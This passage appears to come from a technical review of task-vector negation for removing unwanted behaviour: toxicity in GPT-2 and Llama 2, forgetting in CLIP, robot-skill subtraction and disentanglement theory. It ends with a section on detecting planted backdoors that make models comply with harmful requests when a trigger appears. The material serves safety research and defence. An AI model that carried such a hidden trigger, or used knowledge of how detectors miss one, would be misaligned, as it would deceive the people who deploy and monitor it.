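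MEMIT could combine keys from many harmful exchanges, but Ye and colleagues point out that fitting a chosen set of prompts does not determine what a model will do on others. An edit might work on every question used to build it and fail when the format changes, much as misalignment reappeared in GPT-4o when it had to answer in Python strings. Protecting harmless behaviour with a null space is also difficult, because the same question can draw a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next, and the model's keys are identical in both cases while it reads the question.

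The distinction between ripple effects and leakage is also different for a disposition than for a fact. Editing a fact should leave most answers unchanged, whereas removing a disposition should change answers across many subjects. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which behaviours belong to the disposition and which the model should keep, such as discussing violence in a history lesson. If fine-tuning caused the disposition, they at least do not need to search for a key, because the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning contains everything that the training changed.

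## Subtracting toxicity with a task vector

Toxicity is a disposition of this kind, because a model can write abuse about almost any subject. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues used negation to reduce toxicity in the language model GPT-2 without first locating it in the network.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. The share of toxic texts the model wrote rose from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, trying values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

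To measure toxicity, they had each model write 1,000 texts starting with "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored the results with an automatic classifier. To check for general damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. They used the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's.

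| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the toxic comments less likely. It eliminated toxic texts, but only because the model could no longer produce meaningful language. Fine-tuning on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2 was more practical, but it left more than twice as many toxic texts as negation and raised perplexity more than negation did. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

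The drop from 4.8% to 0.8%, or from 48 texts to 8, is too large to be chance. The results for smaller models were weaker. In GPT-2 Medium, negation lowered the rate from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small, it lowered the rate from 3.7% to 2.5%, but a random vector lowered it to 3.2%. The gap between negation and the random vector is seven texts in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Ilharco and colleagues also tried a wider range of prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Negation helped there too, though they saw a lot of room for improvement on the most challenging prompts.

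Perplexity on Wikipedia is a narrow test of side effects. It would not reveal, for example, whether the model had become worse at discussing racism or summarising an angry letter. Ilharco and colleagues also did not test whether a trigger or brief retraining would bring the toxicity back, so the experiment does not show whether negation removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have since used negation against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination.

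### Forgetting image-classification tasks

The experiments on the image classifier CLIP give a better idea of when negation works, because they covered eight different tasks. The average results hide large differences, as these four tasks show for the largest model:

| Task | Original accuracy | After fine-tuning | After negation | ImageNet after negation (originally 75.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
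| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.4% | 99.8% | 2.7% | 74.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.6% | 98.0% | 6.7% | 72.7% |
| Car models (Cars) | 77.8% | 92.8% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 68.3% | 82.4% | 50.8% | 72.6% |

MNIST has ten digits, so a model that could not tell them apart would score about 10%. The edited model scores 2.7%, so its answers still depend on which digit it is shown but are nearly always wrong. It must have kept some of the information used to recognise digits, which looks more like suppression than removal.

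Ilharco and colleagues found that negation tended to work better on tasks where fine-tuning had raised accuracy more. If a model is already good at a task, further training improves it only slightly, and the resulting vector gives a less clear direction to reverse. They also suspected that cars and scenes were harder to forget because they resemble the images in ImageNet, the control task, but leaving the overlapping classes out of the ImageNet test barely changed the results.

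This is a problem for removing unwanted behaviour, because negation becomes less effective when the model already shows the behaviour strongly. For such cases, Ilharco and colleagues suggest moving the weights only part of the way towards a model trained by gradient ascent. On the image tasks, this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and control accuracy than negation. The GPT-2 comparison used the full gradient-ascent model, so gradient ascent may work better than that comparison suggests.

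### The first-order explanation

A model's output f(x; θ) depends on the input x and the weights θ. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation of the new output:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the pre-trained weights. The gradient, ∇f(x; θ₀), lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The term τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) multiplies the change in each weight by this sensitivity and adds up the results. Subtracting the task vector instead gives

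f(x; θ₀ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) − λτᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

In this approximation, subtracting the vector changes the output by λ times as much as fine-tuning does, in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning raises a model's score for an insult from 2 to 5, subtracting the vector with λ = 1 lowers the score from 2 to −1. On inputs where τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) is zero, neither operation changes the output.

Adding and subtracting a task vector can change a model's outputs in opposite directions without changing its test scores in opposite directions. In the largest CLIP model, average ImageNet accuracy fell by about three percentage points whether Ilharco and colleagues added a task vector or subtracted one. Changing the outputs in either direction can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

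Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the first-order approximation explains why task arithmetic works. They replaced CLIP with a linearised model, whose output is exactly that approximation, and applied the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to it. Adding all eight vectors to the smallest model gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the ordinary version but only 57.1% in the linearised one. Adding tasks therefore relies partly on non-linear effects that the approximation leaves out.

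Negation worked better in the linearised model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted as much of each vector as they could while keeping 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. This lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 48.4% to 24.0% in the ordinary model and to 14.8% in the linearised one. Accuracy fell further, to 10.9%, when they also trained the task vectors on the linearised model. In the largest model, these vectors also lowered target accuracy more than ordinary negation did, to 7.9% compared with 18.0%.

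### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic depends on a property they called weight disentanglement, which does not require a model to be linear. Suppose that two tasks have task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, and that their inputs come from two sets, D₁ and D₂, with no overlap. The model is disentangled for these tasks if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂)

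The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much of each vector to add. The function g₁ must be zero for every input outside D₁, g₂ must be zero outside D₂, and g₀ must be zero inside each set. As a result, the first vector affects only inputs in D₁, the second affects only inputs in D₂, and the model's outputs for all other inputs stay the same. Each additional task adds another term.

For negation, α₁ is −λ, and the definition amounts to perfect locality, meaning that subtracting τ₁ leaves every output outside D₁ unchanged. It does not guarantee that the model forgets the first task, because it does not constrain g₁ inside D₁.

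Real models are only partly disentangled. To measure how much, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared a model edited with both vectors to models edited with just one. The disentanglement error is the fraction of inputs in D₁ for which adding τ₂ changes the prediction, plus the fraction in D₂ for which adding τ₁ does. In CLIP, the error was small near the pre-trained weights but grew when both coefficients were above 1. This may explain why the best values of λ are usually below 1.

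Disentanglement appears to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. After fine-tuning, the smallest networks averaged 48.5% on their individual tasks. But adding their task vectors gave an average of 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% an untrained network scored.

The definition fits digits and cars better than it fits toxicity. As with emergent misalignment, the same prompt can lead to a harmful or a harmless answer, so there is no separate set of toxic inputs that an edit's effects could be limited to.

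Linearising a model does not make it disentangled, even for tasks with separate inputs. The effects of two task vectors add up in a linearised model, but each vector can still affect every input. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) gives the missing condition. For the first vector, τ₁, to have no effect on the second task, τ₁ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) must be zero for every input x in D₂, and the same must hold with the tasks reversed.

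### Conditions for negation

Whether subtraction harms a second task also depends on how the tasks are related. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to sort inputs into two classes, based on whether more tokens match a pattern μ or its opposite, −μ. The inputs also contain irrelevant tokens.

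If the two tasks have patterns μ₁ and μ₂, the number ρ = μ₁ᵀμ₂ measures how they are related. It is positive for aligned tasks, where learning one helps with the other, and negative for contradictory tasks, where learning one makes the other worse. It is zero for irrelevant tasks. The edited model has weights

θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂

and the edit succeeds if the model does well on the first task but badly on the second. The theorem guarantees success for the following values of λ, where c is a positive constant:

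| Relation between the tasks | Values of λ that guarantee success |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant (ρ = 0) | Zero or above |
| Contradictory (ρ < 0) | From a small positive number up to a limit proportional to 1/ρ² |
| Aligned (0 < ρ < 1 − c) | From −c/2 to 0 |

The bound on the first task's error grows with the size of λ, so large subtractions carry a risk even for irrelevant tasks. For aligned tasks, the guarantee covers only models that received little or none of the second task's vector, so it does not cover subtraction. If the tasks are too closely aligned, there is no guarantee for any λ.

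Li and colleagues tested the theorem on an image classifier that had to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first task, 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even digits were green. They then varied the link between colour and parity in the second task and searched for the best λ.

| Relation between the tasks | Odd digits that were red in the second task | Best λ | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
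|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 50% | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 5% | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 90% | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

For aligned tasks, subtracting τ₂ was no better than leaving it out at any tested amount. All the scores are close to those of a classifier that ignores shapes and calls every red digit odd. If the edited models did this, they scored 5.0% in the contradictory case because they applied the first task's colour rule to images where the rule was reversed, not because they forgot how to use colour.

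A test on text showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector taken from a model trained on the first Harry Potter book alone. A score for how closely the model reproduced each book fell by 37.2% for that book and almost as much, 34.7%, for its sequel, but by only 15.1% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

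### Features that tasks share

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) left open the question of how pre-training produces disentanglement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, task-feature specialisation, in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and suppose that a well-trained model uses different columns for different tasks.

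Two tasks that share no columns cannot interfere to first order. The term τ₁ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) is a sum with one part for each column. Training on the first task doesn't change the second task's columns, so their parts are zero. It does change the first task's columns, but these don't affect the output for inputs from the second task, so their parts are zero too. A column that both tasks use can change during training and also affect the second task's outputs, which causes interference.

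Liu and colleagues also prove that under this assumption, columns belonging to different tasks are at right angles. In a pre-trained CLIP model, they find that the angles between columns cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence for specialisation, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly always close to right angles. They treat the angles as a clue to specialisation, not as the cause of disentanglement, and acknowledge that real tasks often share features.

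Both Liu and colleagues and Iurada and colleagues suggest training task vectors differently to reduce interference. Iurada and colleagues update only the weights that have the least effect on the model's outputs. They found that these weights are largely the same for different tasks, so training one vector does not require data from the others. Liu and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of ΔW towards right angles with each other. These methods can help someone training a toxic vector in order to subtract it, but they cannot clean up an existing weight difference, such as one from a training run that accidentally made a model misaligned.

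### Toxicity in Llama 2

Shared features may explain why negation gave mixed results in a larger language model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) report that subtracting an ordinary toxicity vector from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights lowered its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech and harmless statements, the score fell only from 79.1 to 73.1.

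The edit also did more damage than the GPT-2 results might suggest. Average accuracy on four control tasks (mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages) fell from 35.9% to 31.5%. Accuracy fell most on a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 39.0% to 30.1%.

Damirchi and colleagues attribute this to changes that the toxicity vector shares with other fine-tunes of the same model. Training on toxic comments can also teach a model other things, such as how people write online, and training on harmless text may change some of the same features. Subtracting the whole vector reverses those shared changes too.

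A small example shows the effect. Suppose that fine-tuning changes two weights by amounts w₁ and w₂, and that test scores depend on them as follows:

control score = 40 + 5w₁

toxicity score = 50 + 2w₁ + 10w₂

Fine-tuning on toxic text gives τ = (2, 3). Other fine-tunes also change the first weight, so the shared part of τ is (2, 0) and the specific part is (0, 3).

| Edit to the original model | Change in weights | Control score | Toxicity score |
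|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 40 | 50 |
| Add τ | (2, 3) | 50 | 84 |
| Subtract τ | (−2, −3) | 30 | 16 |
| Subtract 0.2τ | (−0.4, −0.6) | 38 | 43.2 |
| Subtract only the shared part | (−2, 0) | 30 | 46 |
| Subtract only the specific part | (0, −3) | 40 | 20 |

Subtracting all of τ greatly reduces toxicity but lowers the control score by a quarter. Keeping 95% of the control score requires a λ of at most 0.2, at which toxicity hardly falls. The shared part causes all of the loss in control score and contributes little to the reduction in toxicity. Subtracting only the specific part achieves most of that reduction without lowering the control score.

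How much subtracting a task vector reduces toxicity depends on which weights produce the behaviour. Suppose the toxicity score were 50 + 10w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ is a weight shared with other skills and w₂ is specific to toxicity. Subtracting the specific part of the vector would lower the score only to 44, and any larger reduction would have to come mostly from the shared part. The same difficulty would arise with a robot whose skills rely on the same movements, or with safety training that changed the same weights as useful skills.

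### Removing the shared part

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which part of a task vector is shared. Damirchi and colleagues estimate it by comparing the vector with those of other fine-tunes, one weight matrix at a time. For two fine-tunes with weight differences ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the method has four steps:

1. Use SVD to find the output directions of each weight difference, and put them in the columns of matrices U₁ and U₂.
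2. Form the projections P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ and P₂ = U₂U₂ᵀ, which keep only the part of a vector that lies in the corresponding subspace.
3. Calculate the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of P₁P₂. A direction that lies in both subspaces has an eigenvalue of 1, because neither projection changes it. An eigenvalue near zero means that the direction has almost no counterpart in the other subspace.
4. Treat directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, and build a projection P_shared from them. The shared part of ΔW₁ is P_sharedΔW₁, and the specific part is ΔW₁ − P_sharedΔW₁.

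The eigenvalues are squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so at a threshold of 0.85, directions count as shared if they are within about 23 degrees of each other. If the threshold is too high, some shared directions stay in the specific part, and subtracting it harms performance on the control tasks. If it is too low, the method discards some of the toxic directions and the edit becomes less effective.

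Damirchi and colleagues built the toxicity vectors by fine-tuning Llama 2 on toxic examples from ToxiGen or RealToxicityPrompts, using a variant of LoRA. They compared the results with public fine-tunes of Llama 2, including models trained on physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and general instructions. They then removed the shared parts and subtracted what remained from the original model.

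This lowered the ToxiGen score from 79.1 to 32.1, a drop of 47 points, or 59%. The paper mistakenly describes this as a 47% reduction. The score on RealToxicityPrompts fell to 5.9. Average accuracy on the control tasks fell from 35.9% before editing to 34.2% with one toxicity vector and 34.7% with the other.

Another method, Model Surgery, did about as well. It trains a classifier on the model's activations to find the rows of the weight matrices most linked to toxicity, then edits those rows. It scored 39.9 on ToxiGen and 5.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, and averaged 34.9% on the control tasks. Damirchi and colleagues took comparison figures from the Model Surgery paper, so some of the differences between methods may come from different experimental set-ups.

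Two other results support the idea that shared changes cause the damage. Control accuracy stayed highest when Damirchi and colleagues compared the toxicity vector with their full collection of fine-tunes, and fell most when they used only two. In CLIP, the shared part of the vectors for handwritten digits and house numbers improved accuracy on traffic signs more than either full vector did, so shared parts can contain generally useful skills. The paper does not report a more direct test, which would be to subtract only the shared part from Llama 2 and check whether this causes most of the loss on the control tasks.

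Because the method compares only output directions, it would also treat changes from two fine-tunes as shared if they write to the same direction in response to completely different inputs. If a weight difference is full-rank, its output directions span the whole space, so every direction in the toxicity vector would count as shared unless the researchers first discarded the smaller singular values.

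What counts as shared also depends on the models compared. Two of the public fine-tunes were "uncensored" models, trained to refuse fewer requests. If they had also become more likely to write toxic text, the method could classify that part of the toxicity vector as shared and leave it in the model.

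## Subtracting one skill from a robot policy

Each robot skill has its own instruction and a clear test of success, so robot skills are easier to tell apart than toxic and harmless answers and allow a more thorough check of locality. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the task vector of one skill at a time from a robot-control model, then tested the edited model on that skill and on all the others.

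### The target-and-control matrix

The model is a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The main policy in the study, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion weights, 0.5 billion of them in its language model. It had learned ten skills from LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a stove.

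For each skill, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate expert from a common starting point using LoRA, which gave them a task vector τ. They then edited the ten-skill policy:

θ_edited = θ_policy − ατ

The scale α plays the same role as λ in Ilharco and colleagues' formula. This edit does not reverse the policy's own training, because τ comes from a different training run. The edit can suppress a skill only if the expert and the policy learned that skill in similar ways.

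Each edited policy attempted each of the ten tasks 20 times. The results form a matrix with one row for each subtracted vector and one column for each task. The diagonal cells show how well each edit suppressed its target task, and the other nine cells in each row show the edit's effect on the control tasks. By contrast, Ilharco and colleagues used only one control task, ImageNet, when they edited CLIP.

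The robot's movements determine what its cameras see next, so a small early error can grow until the task fails. Wang and colleagues therefore measured success over complete attempts, called rollouts, rather than prediction error on single movements, which would have been misleading. In one comparison, adding two task vectors raised prediction error by 0.05 and cut success on a control skill to 0%, while subtracting one vector raised the error by 0.09 but left success on that skill at 90%.

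They also changed the weights by a random vector with the same norm, or overall size, as a task vector. In a preliminary test with four skills, this lowered success at opening the middle drawer from 100% to 75%, whereas subtracting the skill's own vector lowered it to 0%, so the direction of the edit mattered. But the random vector also cut success at putting a bowl in the top drawer from 95% to 40%, which shows that a change of this size can do serious damage even when its direction is random.

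### Three outcomes

Before editing, the policy succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts at every task. The next table shows the results for α = 1. Retention is a control skill's success rate after the edit divided by its rate before.

| Skill subtracted | Success on that skill | Average retention of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0% | 44% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 0% | 64% |
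| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 5% | 51% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 0% | 65% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 15% | 64% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 44% |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 30% | 10% |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 37% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0% | 0% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues counted a target as suppressed if its success rate fell to 20% or less. They counted an edit as separating the target from the controls if it also kept average control success at 40% or above. The first five edits in the table met both conditions, but the 40% threshold is lenient, since each of these edits left at least one control skill with no more than 5% of its original success rate.

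Subtracting a skill's own vector failed to remove the skill in three cases. In one of them, the robot could still put the bowl on the stove every time, even though its success on the other nine skills fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues suspect that the expert's vector points in a different direction from the one the ten-skill policy uses for this task. The last two edits in the table suppressed their target skills only by destroying every skill.

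The result of an edit also depends on the training run that produced the vector. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer expert three times, changing only the order of the data. Subtracting the resulting vectors at α = 1 lowered success on that skill to 0%, 70% and 5%. The matrix uses one run per skill, so a skill that remained after subtraction might have been removed by a vector from another run.

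Subtracting only the vision-language part of the vector still reduced success on the middle drawer to 0%, while subtracting only the part that generates movements left it at 80%. Restricting the edit to the early, middle or late layers of the language model left success at 90% or more. These partial edits were smaller than the full one, so they do not prove that the skill is spread across all the layers.

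### Choosing the scale

Wang and colleagues tested several values of α and chose the smallest at which success on the target fell to 0%. Ilharco and colleagues prioritized control accuracy in their CLIP experiments, using the largest scale that kept at least 95% of it.

The CLIP rule would have left the robot's skills largely intact. At α = 0.5, the robot still opened the middle drawer in 60% of attempts, although success on the three control skills used for this test had already fallen by about 15%. The rule would have allowed a scale of about 0.5 for putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, where success was still 75%, and about 0.7 for putting the bowl in the top drawer, where it was still 85%.

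At α = 1.5, the success rate of every skill fell to 0%, including skills that still worked at α = 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change to the weights, and the damage done by the random vector is consistent with that explanation. The first-order approximation holds only for small changes. Success rates could also change abruptly with α. The robot pushed the plate to the front of the stove in every attempt at α = 0.75 and in none at α = 1.

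Wang and colleagues chose α using 20 starting positions, then tested the five suppressible skills on 20 new ones:

| Skill subtracted | α | Success on that skill | Average retention of the other nine | Success on the worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Bowl in the top drawer | 1 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
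| Push the plate | 1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Suppression carried over to the new positions in all five cases, although a skill that fails 20 times in a row could have a true success rate of up to 16%. Average retention was only 52%. For the cream cheese, raising α from 1 to 1.25 eliminated the remaining successes on the target but cut retention from 64% to 4%. The skills whose α stayed at 1 had almost the same retention on the new positions as on the old ones, so the larger α probably caused the drop.

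Even the best edit damaged skills with no obvious link to its target. After Wang and colleagues subtracted the middle-drawer vector, the robot put the wine bottle on the rack in 8 of 20 attempts, down from 19, and its successes with the cream cheese fell from 18 to 9. It still turned on the stove every time.

Much of this damage is avoidable, since two other removal methods did less of it. From the same starting positions, average success on the control tasks was 73.9% after subtracting the middle-drawer vector, 95.6% after retraining the policy without the drawer skill, and 88.3% after Gradient-Difference, which trains against the unwanted skill while continuing to train on the others. Plain gradient ascent reduced success on every control task to 0%. The subtraction itself takes less than a second and needs no data, but it requires an expert that took 6 to 18 hours to train.

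### Subtracting several skills

Subtracting several vectors is a larger change than subtracting one. If k vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is √k times as long as each vector. Wang and colleagues therefore set α = 1/√k to keep the overall size of the change roughly constant.

Subtracting the vectors for the middle drawer and the wine bottle on the cabinet together reduced success on both targets to 0%, but it also lowered average success on the controls to 10%. Subtracting three or more vectors reduced success on every skill to 0%. An edit of about the same size with only the middle-drawer vector had left average control success at 44%, so size alone does not explain these losses.

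Subtracting the two vectors one after the other at α = 1 did no better. Success on all four tested skills fell to 0%, including putting the bowl on the stove, which had stayed at 100% after the middle-drawer edit alone. Subtracting the vectors in turn gives the same weights as subtracting their sum, which is about 1.4 times as long as either vector.

Wang and colleagues then tried two kinds of projection. One removed the part of each vector that lay in the subspace of the skills to be kept, and the other made the two subtracted vectors perpendicular to each other. At α = 1, both versions reduced the robot's success rate to 0% on the two targets and the control. At α = 0.5, the success rate stayed at 100% on the control, but was still 15% to 40% on the targets. An intermediate scale might have worked better, but they tested only these two.

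*CATA* (2026) describes another problem with repeated removal in vision-language models: later edits can bring back knowledge that earlier ones suppressed. It proposes filtering out the parts of the vectors that conflict in sign.

### Cosine similarity and damage

Making the two vectors orthogonal had little chance of helping, because they were almost orthogonal already. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.011 across all pairs of the ten LIBERO-Goal skills.

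Ilharco and colleagues had also found that task vectors were usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this let them add the vectors with little interference. But small cosines are normal in such high dimensions. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) gives the expected absolute cosine between two random vectors with D entries as about √(2/(πD)), which is roughly 0.00002 for the 1.25 billion weights that Wang and colleagues compared. The skill vectors were much more alike than random ones, but still nearly orthogonal.

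Cosine similarity did not predict which skills an edit would damage. Across eight of the LIBERO-Goal skills, its rank correlation with the loss of control success was −0.03. It also did not explain the differences between task sets. Average cosines were between 0.013 and 0.014 on LIBERO-Goal and three other sets, but no edit on those other three separated the target from the controls. In LIBERO-Object, where every task involves picking up an item and placing it in a basket, average control success fell to 5.8%. Shared movements are a plausible cause, but Wang and colleagues did not test this directly.

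Orthogonal task vectors can interfere because a control skill may depend on weights that its own fine-tuning barely changed. Suppose the skill being removed has task vector (1, 0), the control skill has task vector (0, 1), and the control skill's score is 3w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. Subtracting the first vector lowers that score by 3, even though the vectors are orthogonal. This fits Iurada and colleagues' condition, which involves the gradient of the control skill's output, not its task vector.

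Language models show a similar pattern. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found that the angles between adapters for Llama 3.1 and Mistral only weakly predicted how well the adapters worked together. However, the combined models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the questions in the main test correctly, so there was little performance to predict. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It measured how far the effect of adding two task vectors to Qwen and Llama models differed from the sum of their separate effects, and found that simple comparisons of the weights failed to predict which new pairs would interfere.

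### The relearning probe

To find out whether subtraction had removed a skill or only suppressed it, Wang and colleagues retrained the policy after subtracting the middle-drawer vector. They compared it with the base model, which had never learned to open the drawer and from which they had trained the experts.

| Retraining steps | Edited policy | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 85% | 0% |
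| 500 | 95% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 80% |

The edited policy relearned the skill sooner than the base model, so Wang and colleagues describe the result as masking, meaning that the policy kept much of what it needed for the skill but could no longer use it. The evidence comes from one skill and one training run, and the base model had caught up by step 500. The edited policy may also have relearned faster because it had been trained on nine similar skills and the base model had not. A fairer comparison would be with the policy that Wang and colleagues retrained without the drawer skill.

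*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) supports the masking explanation with a better baseline. It trained a robot policy on a series of tasks until the policy appeared to forget earlier ones. The policy then regained its best performance on those tasks in 6% to 11% of the steps it had originally needed, even though it already knew other tasks when it first learned most of these. Ordinary training, rather than subtraction, had caused the forgetting. In language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless text could restore content that earlier training had suppressed, especially if the sentences had a similar structure.

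Rewording the instruction did not bring the drawer skill back. With three paraphrases, the original policy succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts, while the edited policy failed every time. However, training could still easily reverse the suppression.

### From motor skills to dispositions

Similar results in larger policies suggest that the pattern is not specific to MergeVLA. OpenVLA has 7 billion weights and is built on the language model Llama 2 (*VLA-Forget*, 2026). Wang and colleagues suppressed all three OpenVLA skills that they could meaningfully test, while average control success was 50.8%. A third policy, with 3 billion weights, showed separation for three of four LIBERO-Goal skills but for none of four longer tasks.

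The high rate of suppression may not carry over to dispositions in language models. A robot fails at a task if its movements go slightly wrong, so almost any disruption to a skill counts as suppressing it. An edit to a language model has to replace harmful answers with coherent, harmless ones, and an edit that only disrupted the answers would count as damage.

The target-and-control matrix is easier to transfer. Researchers could subtract vectors for deception, sycophancy and other traits one at a time and, after each edit, measure all the traits and a range of useful skills. The robot results show why they should report the worst control as well as the average, and why they should average locality only over edits that suppressed their target.

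A language-model version would also need several prompt formats. Zhu and colleagues combined a code vector with either a safety vector or a mathematics vector. On plain coding prompts, the pair with the safety vector showed 6.9 percentage points more interference than the pair with the mathematics vector. With the same prompts, the difference was 0.3 points in the format used for fine-tuning and 12.5 points in a chat format that the fine-tuning had not used. These experiments added vectors instead of subtracting them, but they show that a control test in the training format can miss side effects.

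A clean task vector for each target is the hardest thing to reproduce. Wang and colleagues had separate demonstrations of every skill, and found that subtracting a vector obtained by training on many skills at once caused broad damage. *Unmerge* (2026) notes that earlier work on removal by subtraction also assumed that a vector for the unwanted task was available, and tries to learn one from the fine-tuned model instead. When narrow fine-tuning accidentally makes a model misaligned, the weight difference contains both the intended skill and the unwanted disposition, and there may be no separate training data for the disposition.

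## Finding and removing planted backdoors from weight differences

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers plant backdoors themselves, unlike accidental misalignment, so they know the trigger and the behaviour and can score any attempt to find or remove the backdoor. They usually measure the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour) and clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger).

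### Watching the largest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for backdoors without knowing the trigger or having the fine-tuning data. Their method has four steps:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the attention block's output matrix and the MLP's final matrix. Subtract the base model's version of each from the fine-tuned version.
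2. Use SVD on each difference and keep the 20 output directions u with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, called calibration data. For each direction, calculate the cosine similarity uᵀh/‖h‖ with the activation h of every token, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

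If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a trigger by writing strongly along u, a triggered prompt should produce an unusually high or low similarity. For example, if the similarities for ordinary tokens stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the method flags a new prompt that reaches 0.4.

False alarms become rarer as the calibration data grows. If prompts arrive in random order, the chance that the nth prompt sets a new record high or low for one direction is at most 2/n. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so keeping this bound below 1% takes about 256,000 prompts. The real rate can be much lower if one odd prompt sets records for many directions at once.

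Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They measured false alarms on the calibration data and on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Training method | Triggered prompts flagged | False alarms, calibration data | False alarms, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger designs | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| LoRA, multi-trigger design | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
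| Full fine-tuning, three trigger designs | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report a detection rate of 93% to 100%, which excludes the second row. They think the method did worse there because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration data. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words.

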